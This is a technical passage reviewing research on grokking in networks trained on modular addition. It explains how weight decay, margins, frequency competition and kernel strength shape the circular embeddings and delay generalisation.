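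To explain how the parallelograms arise, they replaced the real loss with a simpler one. It is the average of

‖Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ‖²

over training pairs with equal sums, divided by the total squared length of the embeddings. Here Eᵢ is the embedding of i. Each pair of training examples with the same answer contributes one equation, and with enough equations the only solution is an evenly spaced line. For the numbers 0 to 9, this becomes likely once the training set contains about 40 per cent of the 55 sums. Trained networks changed behaviour at about the same fraction. Above it, more data made the embeddings line up faster, as the simplified loss predicts.

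This simplified loss contains no weight decay. Liu and colleagues applied weight decay to the decoder but not to the embeddings in the toy experiments they used to map training outcomes. Regular embeddings can therefore arise from sharing one decoder, without weight decay on the embeddings.

The parallelogram measure does not apply directly to embeddings on a circle. With p = 7 and one frequency, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both equal 1 modulo 7, but adding the embeddings gives (−1.12, −0.54) for the first pair and (0.40, 0.19) for the second. These points are far apart, although they lie on the same line through the origin. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a broader definition, one that treats two points as close if the decoder gives them the same answer.

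Squaring can make the two points line up. It maps (x, y) to (x² − y², 2xy), which doubles the angle, so both sums then point in the direction of the embedding of 1. Their lengths still differ. The length is 1.56 for 3 + 5 and 0.20 for 2 + 6, so the signal for 2 + 6 is only an eighth as strong. At frequency 2 the order reverses, and the lengths are 0.20 for 3 + 5 and 3.25 for 2 + 6. This is a further advantage of using several frequencies in a network that adds its embeddings.

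He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that a trained ReLU network relies on a similar squaring effect. When they replaced its ReLUs with x² or the absolute value of x, without retraining it, its accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. With x or x³, which change sign when the input does, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, no better than guessing for p = 23.

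### Why circles need smaller weights than memorising

Many networks reproduce the full table without using waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked which of the networks that reproduce the table has the smallest weights. Cross-entropy has no lowest value at finite weights, so they compared the margins of networks at a fixed norm. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all examples in the table, between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score. They relied on an existing theorem that the networks with the lowest penalised loss approach the largest possible margin as λ approaches zero.

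They studied a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron computes (uₐ + v_b)², where uₐ and v_b are its input weights for a and b, and multiplies the result by a vector w of output weights. If all of a neuron's weights double, its contribution to the scores grows eightfold. Their theorem uses the L2,3 norm, which matches this cubic growth. It is calculated by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector, adding the cubes and taking the cube root. Ordinary weight decay penalises a different norm.

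For the full table and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, they proved that the largest possible margin is

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

Every network that reaches it has neurons with a single frequency each, and the network as a whole uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

A neuron does best with one frequency. Its average gap is proportional to a sum with one term per frequency, and each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in u, v and w. If the neuron divides its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each frequency's three strengths are lower by a factor of √2 than they would be with a single frequency. Each product is then 0.35 of the single-frequency product, and the two add up to 0.71 of it.

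For the network as a whole, by contrast, an equal mix of frequencies gives the largest minimum gap between the right answer's score and any wrong answer's. With p = 7, the values of cos w(a + b − c) over the seven possible answers sum to zero at any frequency. If the right answer scores 1, the six wrong answers must average −1/6, so the average gap is 7/6 whichever frequencies the network uses. The smallest gap cannot exceed this average, and equals it only if all six wrong answers score the same, which requires an equal mix of all three frequencies. A single frequency has a smallest gap of 0.38, less than a third as large.

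Morwani and colleagues also describe a lookup network, which memorises each pair with two dedicated neurons. When its weights are rescaled to give the largest possible margin in the L2,3 norm, that margin is about 0.385/n for n memorised pairs. For the full table at p = 113, the best Fourier network has a margin 7.6 times as large. But a network only has to fit its training pairs, and the lookup network has the larger margin when there are fewer than about 1,700 of them, or 13 per cent of the table. The true threshold could be higher, since a better way of memorising might exist. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has a different architecture but showed the same tendency, failing to generalise within 40,000 steps when trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the table.

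In Morwani and colleagues' experiments, with p = 71 and 500 hidden neurons, the squaring network approached the predicted margin, and nearly every neuron had one frequency. A ReLU network trained with an ordinary L2 penalty came close to this pattern, with about 90 per cent of a typical neuron's squared input weights at one frequency.

### Small weights and held-out pairs

Morwani and colleagues' theorem covers the full table, so it leaves no held-out pairs for testing generalisation. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved results about how many examples a network needs. They compared networks with small weights to kernel methods, which predict the answer for a new example from its similarity to the training examples. A kernel method uses a measure of similarity that is fixed before training. A network behaves roughly like a kernel method early in training, while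 its internal features have barely changed.

The argument against kernels relies on the network receiving numbers as unordered symbols. If we rename the inputs and answers at random, the new table is exactly as hard to learn as the old one, for both the kernel method and the network. The kernel method's fixed measure of similarity would therefore have to work for all these scrambled tables at once, and no measure does.

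In one version of the task, the input is one of p³ possible triples (a, b, c), and the target is p if c is the right answer and 0 otherwise. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that any kernel method that treats the symbols alike has an average squared error at least half that of always answering zero, unless it trains on a fixed fraction of all the triples. They also found that the fixed similarity measure of their own network can fit the training data exactly. These results explain why a network can fit its training examples early on and still fail on the rest.

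A network that has left this regime can do much better. If it fits the training data exactly, has at least 8p hidden neurons, and keeps its largest weight within a constant factor of the smallest possible value, its error relative to always answering zero falls roughly in proportion to p²/n, where n is the number of training triples. The fraction of triples required therefore shrinks like 1/p as p grows. For the usual version of the task, which is classification among p answers, Mohamadi and colleagues' bound on the required fraction shrinks like p^(−1/3). Both results ignore logarithmic factors.

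These theorems assume a limit on the largest weight, whereas an L2 penalty penalises the sum of squared weights. Mohamadi and colleagues justify limiting the largest weight with a result about AdamW, which shows that when AdamW uses the whole training set at each step, it can converge only to stationary points of a problem in which no weight exceeds 1/λ in size. But a limit on the largest weight doesn't favour using fewer directions, so the theorems help to explain generalisation but not low rank.

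### Few frequencies or all of them?

Morwani and colleagues' best network uses all 56 frequencies at p = 113, so its input weights have rank 112 out of a possible 113. Nanda and colleagues' transformers used two to five frequencies. These results would contradict each other if small weights favoured low rank in both cases.

The choice of norm can explain much of the difference. In the squaring network, a frequency's contribution to the scores grows as the cube of its weights. If k frequencies share a fixed sum of squared weights equally, each contributes k^(−3/2) times as much as a single frequency would, and together they contribute k^(−1/2) times as much. Under an L2 penalty, spreading the weights over k frequencies therefore reduces the scores by a factor of √k. The L2,3 norm removes this disadvantage because it sums cubes instead of squares.

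The table applies this to p = 113, under the assumption that all the frequencies in use are equally strong and each produces a clean cosine. The gaps are relative to the score the right answer would have if one frequency used the whole weight budget.

| Frequencies used | Rank | Smallest gap, L2,3 norm fixed | Smallest gap, L2 norm fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
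| All 56 | 112 | 1.01 | 0.13 |

With the L2,3 norm fixed, using all 56 frequencies (nearly full rank) gives more than twice the gap of using Nanda and colleagues' five (rank ten). With the ordinary L2 norm fixed, using the five gives a gap 1.6 times as large as using all 56. The better rank for the same network therefore depends on the norm. It also depends on the size of the table, since at p = 7 using all three frequencies is better than using one or two under both norms.

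The architecture has a similar effect. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer, scores grow only as the square of the weights, so spreading the weights over many frequencies does not increase the L2 penalty. Consistent with this, the neurons in Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network were spread almost evenly over all the frequencies despite its L2 penalty. A transformer multiplies more weight matrices together, so spreading should increase the penalty more than in the squaring network. Depth strengthens the preference for low rank in deep linear networks in the same way. The calculation is only suggestive for transformers, though, because it leaves out attention and the embedding matrix that all the neurons share.

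### Competition between frequencies

Training may not find the solution with the largest margin, and the starting weights also influence which frequencies remain. He and colleagues tracked this in a network with 512 hidden ReLU neurons, trained on the full addition table for p = 23. Every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies, for a rank of 22 out of 23.

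A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency. He and colleagues track each frequency's strength and its phase, which is the position of its peak. A frequency grows fastest when the phase of the neuron's output weights is twice that of its input weights. Training brings the phases into this alignment, and growth speeds up as the frequency gets stronger. A frequency that starts out slightly stronger or better aligned therefore outgrows the others until it dominates the neuron.

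They proved this for a squaring network with small starting weights and no penalty in the loss, so each neuron can settle on one frequency without weight decay. This competition does not reduce the number of frequencies in the whole network, because the neurons do not affect each other while the weights are small. Different neurons end up with different frequencies, and a wide network is likely to include them all. He and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of neurons, covering all frequencies with evenly spread phases gave the largest gap between right and wrong answers.

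In a transformer, all neurons read from one embedding matrix. A frequency that becomes strong there is available to every neuron, so competition could eliminate other frequencies from the whole network. This could help explain why transformers keep so few frequencies. The other explanation is that spreading weights across more frequencies increases the L2 penalty. None of these papers tests the two explanations against each other.

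He and colleagues summarise two related accounts from 2025. Kunin and colleagues describe learning as alternating between a step in which inactive neurons move towards the most useful new feature and one in which active neurons reduce the loss. Tian divides grokking into three stages, in which features first barely change, then develop independently and then interact.

To study grokking, He and colleagues trained their network on 75 per cent of the pairs with λ = 2 and η = 0.0001. The network first memorised the training pairs, while each neuron still contained a mixture of frequencies. At this point it also answered a held-out pair correctly if the training set contained the same two numbers in reverse order, because it adds its two inputs and so ignores their order. It got all the other held-out pairs wrong.

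The test loss then fell sharply as weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron, while the dominant frequency kept growing. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay became the stronger influence and slowly raised test accuracy towards 100 per cent. The total weight norm was still rising when the test loss began to fall, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' transformer the sum of squared weights had already been falling for thousands of steps at that point. Generalisation can therefore begin before the total norm falls, even when weight decay is removing individual frequencies.

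### Singular values as generalisation arrives

Frequencies are useful only for tasks with a suitable structure, but any weight matrix has singular values. In *Grokking, Rank Minimization and Generalization in Deep Learning*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) tracked these values during grokking and found that the network reached a low-rank solution at the same time as it began to generalise. They consider weight decay crucial to this fall in rank. A longer version of the work, reprinted in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that the singular values of a matrix change at unequal rates, and that the way they change differs between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random ones.

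For modular addition, this agrees with the Fourier observations. When an embedding matrix goes from many frequencies to five, all but about ten of its singular values become negligible. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) introduces Fourier frequency density, a measure that is low when a few frequencies dominate. This density fell as networks grokked modular addition. For modular multiplication, a better indicator of grokking was whether cosine or sine waves had come to dominate.

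Although rank and generalisation change together, one may not cause the other. A fall in rank could be a by-product of removing memorised answers. Correct answers also don't require a low rank, since He and colleagues' network computes the whole table for p = 23 using 22 of the 23 possible directions.

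## How does weight decay reshape embeddings after the data are fitted?

After a network fits its training data, weak weight decay slowly moves it to other solutions that also fit the data but have smaller weights. These solutions can give different answers on held-out examples, so test accuracy can change while the training loss stays almost the same. In a simulation of modular addition, this movement alone arranged random embeddings into circles. But models with fixed features also show a delay between fitting the training data and generalising, so late generalisation does not prove that a network has learned new features.

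### First fitting, then shrinking

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that gradient flow with very small λ has two phases. In the first, the weights follow nearly the same path as without weight decay and typically reach a fitting solution. In the second, which begins at a time of order 1/λ, the weights move along the set of fitting solutions in the direction that lowers their norm fastest. Musat reached a very similar conclusion in the 2025 paper that contains the 1 + 1 = 2 example.

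The reason for the second phase is that the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to the set of fitting solutions. Let F(θ) list the network's outputs on all the training examples, let y list the labels, and let J be the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. With the loss ‖F(θ) − y‖², the gradient is

∇L = 2Jᵀ(F(θ) − y)

Now take a direction v that runs along the set. Moving along v does not change the outputs, so Jv = 0 and

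v·∇L = 2(Jv)·(F(θ) − y) = 0

Jv is exactly zero only on the set, where the gradient is zero anyway. Slightly off the set, Jv is small, and Musat proved that the cosine of the angle between v and the gradient is at most a constant times the distance to the set. He illustrates this with the loss (y − x²)², for which the fitting solutions form a parabola. At a distance of 0.1 from the point (1, 1), measured inwards, the gradient is 2.2 degrees from perpendicular to the curve, and at a distance of 0.01 it is 0.2 degrees from perpendicular.

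Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero with strength λ‖θ‖. The loss gradient cancels the part of this pull that points away from the set of weights that fit the data exactly, because leaving the set would raise the loss. It does not oppose the part that runs along the set, so the weights move along it at a speed proportional to λ. They also stay close to the set, because gradient flow never raises the penalised loss. If a run starts from an exact fit of norm R, its loss therefore never exceeds λR²/2.

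This claim is stronger than saying that the norm falls. Musat also trained a model with three weights on the single example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The weights that fit this example form a plane, and the norm could fall along many paths. From every starting point he tried, the weights first reached the plane and then moved straight towards (1, 1, 1).

### What the proofs assume

Both proofs use gradient flow and let λ approach zero. Musat also assumes a squared-error loss and a smooth network with at least as many weights as training outputs. Boursier and colleagues allow other smooth losses if the weights stay bounded without weight decay. This condition excludes cross-entropy when the network can classify all its training examples correctly, since the weights then grow without limit. Many modular-addition experiments, including Nanda and colleagues', use cross-entropy.

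The set of fitting solutions must also be smooth where the weights move. Musat proved that it is smooth for almost every choice of labels, but the labels in modular addition are one particular arrangement of zeros and ones, which could be an exception.

Neither proof implies better predictions. Boursier and colleagues describe theirs as a pure optimisation result and link it to generalisation only through the common observation that networks with smaller weights often generalise better. The weights can also stop where the norm is stationary along the set, even if another fitting solution has a smaller norm.

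Boursier and colleagues tested the account on matrix completion, where smaller factors mean a smaller nuclear norm. They hid half the entries of a 20-by-20 matrix of rank three and trained two factors with ten columns each at λ = 0.001. By time 1, the product of the factors fitted the observed entries, but it had large singular values and predicted the hidden entries poorly. From about time 100, all but three singular values began to fall towards zero, and by about time 10,000 the product matched the true matrix. The theorem covers the approach to this solution but not the solution itself, because in their analysis of matrix completion the set of fitting solutions is smooth only where the factors, stacked into one matrix, have full rank. The balanced factors of a low-rank product do not have full rank when stacked.

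They saw the same pattern in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which the theorem doesn't cover because ReLUs are not smooth. The network first fitted ten points with a jagged function and much later reached one with only a few bends, as one would expect from Savarese and colleagues' formula.

Musat tested the predicted direction on addition modulo 11, using five networks with 128 hidden ReLU neurons, a squared-error loss and λ = 0.0002 (converted). He estimated the direction along the fitting set that lowers the norm fastest and compared it with the change in the weights over ten steps. The two matched best while the networks were generalising. The test is small, with only seven held-out pairs.

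### A cost for the embeddings alone

The general result applies to all the weights at once. To study the embeddings separately, Musat derived a minimization objective that depends only on them. The network adds the embeddings of a and b, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by an output matrix W. E is the embedding matrix. Each row of H holds the hidden activations for one training pair, and the same row of Y holds a 1 for the correct answer and 0 elsewhere. The network's scores are HW.

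Musat assumes that W is always the best output matrix for the current embeddings. If there are more hidden neurons than training pairs, W can usually fit the data exactly, and as λ approaches zero the best choice is the exact fit with the smallest norm:

W = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y

Multiplying by H confirms that HW = Y. Any other exact fit adds columns perpendicular to every row of H, which can only make W larger. The squared norm of W is

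Tr(WᵀW) = Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹HHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y) = Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y)

The loss is zero, so only the penalty remains:

cost of E = (λ/2) [ ‖E‖² + Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y) ]

In Musat's convention, the cost is λ times the bracketed expression. Under either convention, λ multiplies the whole cost, so it sets how fast the embeddings move but not which path they take.

The first term favours short embeddings. The second term is the size of the output matrix that these embeddings require. This size depends on HHᵀ, which contains the dot product of the hidden activations for every two training pairs and so measures how similarly the network represents them.

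Suppose there are only two training pairs, whose activations have length one and dot product s. If both pairs have the same answer, the second term is 2/(1 + s). If they have different answers, it is 2/(1 − s²). Both expressions equal 2 at s = 0. At s = 0.9, the term is 1.05 for the same answer and 10.5 for different answers. The term is therefore smaller when pairs with the same answer have similar activations and pairs with different answers have dissimilar ones.

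The two terms also fix the overall scale, because the penalty is lowest when both layers have the same norm, as with the two weights of a single ReLU neuron. Once the norms are equal, the penalty can fall further only if the arrangement of the embeddings changes.

The same embedding appears in many training pairs, so changing it to suit one pair affects the others that contain it. The cost function can therefore influence held-out pairs, although it has no term for them. Liu and colleagues' simplified loss also rewarded equal sums for pairs with the same answer, but they assumed this reward as a model of training, whereas Musat derives it from the penalty on the output matrix.

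The assumption about W is more accurate for fitting the data than for shrinking the weights. The output layer can quickly restore the fit when the embeddings change, but weight decay removes its unnecessary weights at a rate of about λ, no faster than it moves the embeddings. The cost function may therefore predict the final arrangement of the embeddings better than it predicts the exact timing.

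### Circles without a training error

Musat then simulated the embeddings under this cost for addition modulo 37. He used 70 per cent of the 703 pairs for training and 512 hidden neurons, slightly more than the number of training pairs. The embeddings started at random and followed the gradient of the cost. The formula above supplied the output matrix, so the training loss was exactly zero throughout.

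In five runs, test accuracy stayed no better than chance for about 500 steps and reached 100 per cent after about 2,000. A training time of 1/λ is 1,000 steps here, so generalisation was complete at about 2/λ.

The embeddings had meanwhile formed circles, because the cosine and sine parts for each frequency became equally long and perpendicular. Different frequencies relied on different hidden neurons, which placed their circles in separate planes. These measurements describe the shape of the circles, not their number, so they do not show that the embedding matrix lost rank.

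The simulation had no training error left to correct, so it is strong evidence that reducing the norm is enough to produce both the delay and the circles in this network. It is weaker evidence for other architectures, and the derivation covers only two-layer networks trained on a squared-error loss.

### Large starting weights and a sudden switch

At the start of Musat's simulation, the output matrix is already as small as the random embeddings allow, but the network fails on held-out pairs. It acts as a kernel method, and the starting embeddings determine how it measures similarity. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved that large starting weights can keep a whole network in this state for a long time, in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*.

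Their theorem covers smooth networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. They take a fixed set of starting weights for which the output is zero, multiply them by a large number α, and make the weight decay strength λ small. At first, weight decay shrinks the weights while their direction hardly changes, so their size at time t is about αe^(−λt) times their size before scaling. Because the weights are large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the data. The features therefore stay almost fixed, and the network gives the same predictions as a kernel method.

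This stops working once αe^(−λt) falls to about 1, which happens at

t ≈ (1/λ) ln α

The network must then change the direction of its weights substantially to keep fitting the data. Lyu and colleagues proved that, for large α, the network still behaves as a kernel method at any fixed fraction of this time less than one. Slightly after this time, it comes close to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the weight norm while fitting the data. The switch can therefore look sudden even though the weights shrink gradually.

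They demonstrated it on a multiplication table with 97 rows and columns, whose entries are ij/97². The table has rank one. They trained on 5 per cent of the entries and represented the whole table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, with U and V both starting at ten times the identity matrix. If A is a small change to U, then

UUᵀ ≈ α²I + α(A + Aᵀ)

At first, each entry of the table depends only on the matching entries of A, so the model behaves like a single matrix and leaves an entry at zero unless the training data include it or its mirror image. Once the identity part has decayed, the term AAᵀ is no longer negligible, and the L2 penalty favours a small nuclear norm, as it does for a product of two matrices.

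With α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, the training loss reached its minimum in about 10 steps, but the test loss fell sharply only after about a million steps. The formula gives about 230,000 steps, which is reasonable for a result that is exact only as α goes to infinity. Lyu and colleagues also proved that, with enough observed entries and slightly randomised starting weights, training eventually recovers a low-rank table to within a small error.

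In a network with one hidden layer trained on addition modulo 97, multiplying the starting weights by up to 100 delayed generalisation in the same way.

The later solution can also generalise worse than the earlier one. Lyu and colleagues trained a linear classifier whose weight for each input is a difference of two squares, u² − v². The L2 penalty on u and v then favours using few inputs. Test accuracy rose to 100 per cent late in training when only three of 100,000 inputs mattered. When the correct rule depended on many inputs, the classifier first reached 100 per cent test accuracy and later fell to nearly 50 per cent, a drop they call "misgrokking".

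Lyu and colleagues' theorem covers classification, while Boursier and colleagues' theorem does not. But Boursier and colleagues describe the whole path between the early and late solutions, and their result does not require large starting weights.

### The same delay with fixed features

Delayed generalisation can occur without learning new features. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that it can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. The features in their model are fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that multiply them.

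The reason is the same as in the 1 + 1 = 2 example. With more features than training examples, the data leave some directions in the weights unconstrained, and only weight decay shrinks the random starting weights along those directions. How fast the model fits the training data therefore barely depends on λ, while its test error stays high for a time proportional to 1/λ.

In their main experiments, they used 100 examples, 1,000 random features, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. Their bounds imply that the training loss falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test loss stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. Reducing λ tenfold makes the 12,000-step bound ten times larger and leaves the 1,500-step bound unchanged.

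Reaching that test loss requires very little learning, because the features were so small and the true weights so short that a model that always outputs zero would have a test loss of 0.001. The late improvement came from weight decay shrinking random starting weights that had nothing to do with the true rule. The theorem is more general, since it guarantees any chosen accuracy given enough examples, noiseless labels and a small enough λ.

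Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, further divided the unconstrained directions into those that change the model's answers on unseen inputs and those that change no answer at all, like a weight attached to an input that is always zero. Weight decay shrinks both at the same rate, but only the first group, which Kim calls the grokking subspace, causes the slow fall in test loss.

He also calculated the effect of momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. With an L2 penalty and weak decay, the number of steps needed to shrink the grokking part from size r to size ε is about

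((1 − β)/(ηλ)) ln(r/ε)

Decoupled weight decay doesn't have the factor 1 − β, so it takes ten times as many steps as an L2 penalty with the same λ when β = 0.9.

When Kim trained networks on modular addition, the delay before generalisation was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), as his theory predicts, with an exponent of 1.01. But the theory holds the features fixed, and Mohamadi and colleagues showed that kernel methods with fixed features need far more of the addition table to generalise. Kim therefore says his theory does not explain how new features form or why test accuracy jumps suddenly.

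We would therefore expect a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) whether weight decay only removes leftover starting weights or reshapes the embeddings. A delay alone also does not prove that weight decay is the cause, since *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives a statistical model in which delayed generalisation still occurs without weight decay.

### Measuring the features directly

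To distinguish these cases, researchers have to measure the features during training. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) used two measurements in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. The first, the Fourier fraction, is the share of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on (a + b) mod p. For the second, they repeatedly froze the hidden activations, fitted a new output layer to the training pairs by ridge regression, and tested it on the held-out pairs. If the features were fixed, this refit would give the same accuracy at every step.

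They trained 20 networks with 512 hidden ReLU neurons on 80 per cent of the pairs for addition modulo 31. Before starting these runs, they chose to analyse steps 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout those steps, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its cross-entropy on those pairs varied by less than 8 per cent. Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98 per cent, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. For comparison, the fraction is only 0.4 in Morwani and colleagues' network with the largest margin, because squaring also produces waves that do not depend on the sum.

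The refit reached 90 per cent accuracy at step 6,500, at least 3,000 steps before any of the networks did, so the hidden activations became useful for held-out pairs before the networks' own output layers used them well. But the refit does not distinguish changes in the activations' directions from changes in their size.

These networks had a cross-entropy of about 1.5, so they were not moving along a set of solutions with zero loss. That cross-entropy corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.2 for the right answer, which is enough for correct classification if every other answer is less likely. At that level, the weights can also change without changing the average confidence.

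The result also depends on an unusual optimiser. Apart from weight decay, every update had a fixed length however small the gradient was, so the steps did not shrink when the loss flattened. Updates to the hidden weights were also equally large along each of the gradient's singular directions. The experiment shows that features can improve during a plateau, but it does not isolate the contribution of weight decay.

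Kumar and Sankaranarayanan clarify that contribution with a theorem about a specially constructed network. One group of neurons classifies all the training pairs correctly. A second group responds only to held-out pairs and gives them wrong answers, and a third affects no answers. As weight decay shrinks the last two groups, the training scores hardly change, but held-out accuracy rises from zero to 100 per cent. The Fourier fraction rises by about 0.1, mainly because decay removes other activity. A rise in this fraction can therefore reflect the removal of old features as well as the growth of new ones. The construction needs more than 500,000 neurons at p = 101, and the theorem does not show that training from ordinary random weights would reach it.

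The same measurements differ in a one-layer transformer trained on a fifth of the pairs for addition modulo 113. In all ten runs, held-out accuracy reached at least 99.9 per cent, and training cross-entropy rose by 18 to 55 per cent as that accuracy improved. This rise required an adjustable output scale that decayed slowly and made the network less confident. Without this scale, the cross-entropy fell by 7 to 10 per cent.

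Here the refit reached 50 per cent accuracy about 1,200 steps after the network. It gave equal weight to all 56 frequencies, whereas the vector entering the transformer's output layer contained only 7 to 13. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan limited the refit to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data, it reached that accuracy about 700 steps before the network. Limiting the network's own scores to those frequencies gave about the same improvement, which suggests that the network already contained the useful waves and that the remaining memorised terms were hiding them.

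## How much weight decay is too little or too much for generalisation?

If weight decay is too weak, the network fits its training data and then moves towards smaller weights so slowly that the run ends before it generalises. If weight decay is too strong, the weights that minimise the training loss plus the penalty no longer fit the data, and further training doesn't help.

The lower limit on the weight decay coefficient λ usually depends on the training budget. Below it, the network does not generalise within the allotted number of steps, so a longer run lowers the limit. The upper limit is usually a value of λ at which the result of unlimited training changes. With unlimited training there may be no lower limit, because every positive λ favours a generalising solution over a memorising one that fits equally well but has larger weights.

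### A map of four outcomes

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues mapped both limits in their 2022 work on addition. They varied the learning rate and weight decay of the decoder and sorted the runs by when training and held-out accuracy passed 90 per cent. They called a run "comprehension" if held-out accuracy reached that level within 1,000 steps of training accuracy, and "grokking" if it took longer. If only training accuracy passed 90 per cent within 100,000 steps, they called it "memorisation", and if neither did, "confusion". Grokking occurred in a band of settings between comprehension and memorisation.

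The boundary between grokking and memorisation is a training-budget threshold by definition, because it depends on the 100,000-step limit. The boundary between comprehension and grokking also depends on a time limit, and would move if the cut-off were 2,000 steps instead of 1,000. Confusion at strong decay could reflect an equilibrium threshold, but a poor learning rate can also prevent a network from fitting its data, and the map does not show which is the cause.

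### The error that remains after fitting

In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derive both kinds of threshold from one pair of equations. Their theory covers networks trained with squared error and an L2 penalty, and starts from the small error that weight decay leaves after a network has fitted its training data.

They measure what a network can easily learn with the neural tangent kernel, K = JJᵀ, where J is the matrix of slopes of the training outputs with respect to the weights. Take a pattern u across all the training outputs, such as one of the waves in modular addition, scaled to length one. The kernel strength of that pattern is

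k = uᵀKu

This is the squared length of the gradient of the output along u. When k is large, a small change to the weights can greatly change the output along u.

The loss is c/2 times the sum of squared errors, plus the usual penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², where c depends on how the code averages the errors. Let μ = λ/c, and let time t advance by cη with each training step. Let y be the size of the target along u and r the part of it that the network's output still lacks, so the output along u is y − r.

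Two forces act on this output. The loss gradient raises it at the rate kr, and weight decay lowers it at the rate 2μ(y − r). The factor of 2 arises because doubling every weight in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases quadruples its output. If the kernel stays fixed, the two rates balance at

r = 2μy/(k + 2μ)

A pattern with k = 18μ has a remaining error of 10 per cent of its target, and one with k = 2μ has a remaining error of 50 per cent. Weight decay therefore leaves the largest relative errors in the patterns that the network represents most weakly. The network can still classify every training example correctly, because the correct class only needs the highest score.

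### How the error strengthens features

In a real network the kernel changes, and the remaining error is one of the causes. For a single pattern, Pracher and colleagues reduce training to two equations:

dr/dt = 2μy − (k + 2μ)r

dk/dt = ar − 2μk

In the second equation, the error strengthens the pattern at the rate ar, while weight decay weakens it at the rate 2μk. The number a measures how much correcting the output along u also increases k. Pracher and colleagues assume that a is positive and roughly constant, and that different patterns barely affect each other, but none of these assumptions follows from the architecture.

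The error usually settles much faster than the kernel strength. Substituting its balance value into the second equation gives

dk/dt = 2μ(ay/(k + 2μ) − k)

Weight decay multiplies the whole expression, so it sets how fast the pattern grows as well as opposing that growth. Weaker decay leaves less error, and a smaller error strengthens the pattern more slowly. Since μt equals ηλ times the number of steps, the number of steps by which weak decay delays growth is proportional to 1/(ηλ).

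Growth stops when k(k + 2μ) = ay, or

k = −μ + √(μ² + ay)

For example, k settles at 0.86 when a = y = 1 and μ = 0.15. If the target does not contain the pattern, y is zero and k decays to zero.

Under this formula, a useful pattern never disappears completely, whereas singular-value thresholding in two-layer linear networks removes weak patterns entirely. The results differ because the formula assumes that a is constant. In a two-layer linear network with balanced factors, a equals 2k, so it shrinks with the pattern. Substituting a = 2k gives a remaining error of μ, and a pattern whose target is smaller than μ vanishes. The constant-a formula is therefore least reliable where decay is strong enough to remove a pattern.

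### Four limits on generalisation

Pracher and colleagues model generalisation as requiring a kernel strength of g. The model answers a held-out example correctly once the correct answer's score exceeds the score of every wrong answer. If this happens for many examples at similar values of the kernel strength k, accuracy can jump even though k grows smoothly.

A run can fail because it has too few steps. If k starts at k₀, the number of steps it needs is

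(1/(2ηλ)) ∫ (k + 2μ)/(ay − k² − 2μk) dk, integrated from k₀ to g

This gives a training-budget threshold, because a longer run permits a smaller ηλ.

Too much weight decay can also put the required strength g out of reach. The pattern stops growing before g if μ is above (ay − g²)/(2g), and approaches g without ever reaching it if μ equals this value. Just below this threshold, growth is slow, so more weight decay can lengthen the wait. With a = y = 1, for example, raising k from 0.9 to 0.98 takes about 403 units of time at μ = 0.001, 54 at μ = 0.01 and 76 at μ = 0.02. Above μ = 0.0202, k never reaches 0.98.

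Stronger decay can also prevent the network from fitting its training data. For a typical training pattern, whose strength is now k, the output reaches a fraction k/(k + 2μ) of the target. If fitting the data requires at least a fraction m, μ can be at most k(1 − m)/(2m). This limit is also an equilibrium threshold.

Finally, training becomes unstable if the steps are too large. For a fixed kernel, each step multiplies the distance between an error and its balance value by 1 − η(ck + 2λ). If this factor is below −1, the error overshoots by more each time, so stability requires

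η < 2/(c·k_max + 2λ)

where k_max is the kernel's largest eigenvalue. This is a limit on the learning rate, which more training steps cannot lift.

### Tests on 7,560 small networks

Pracher and colleagues tested these limits with addition modulo 23. They trained a network with 256 hidden ReLU neurons on 368 of the 529 pairs, once for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 decay strengths. All 7,560 runs had the same starting weights and lasted 24,000 updates. The loss averaged the squared error over examples and answers, which makes c = 1/4,232.

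The runs fell into the predicted regions. At weak decay and low learning rates, the networks memorised the training data. Increasing either moved them into a region where both training and held-out accuracy ended above 90 per cent. Under strong decay, some runs fitted the data and then lost the fit, including one that reached 94.8 per cent training accuracy and ended at 20.4 per cent.

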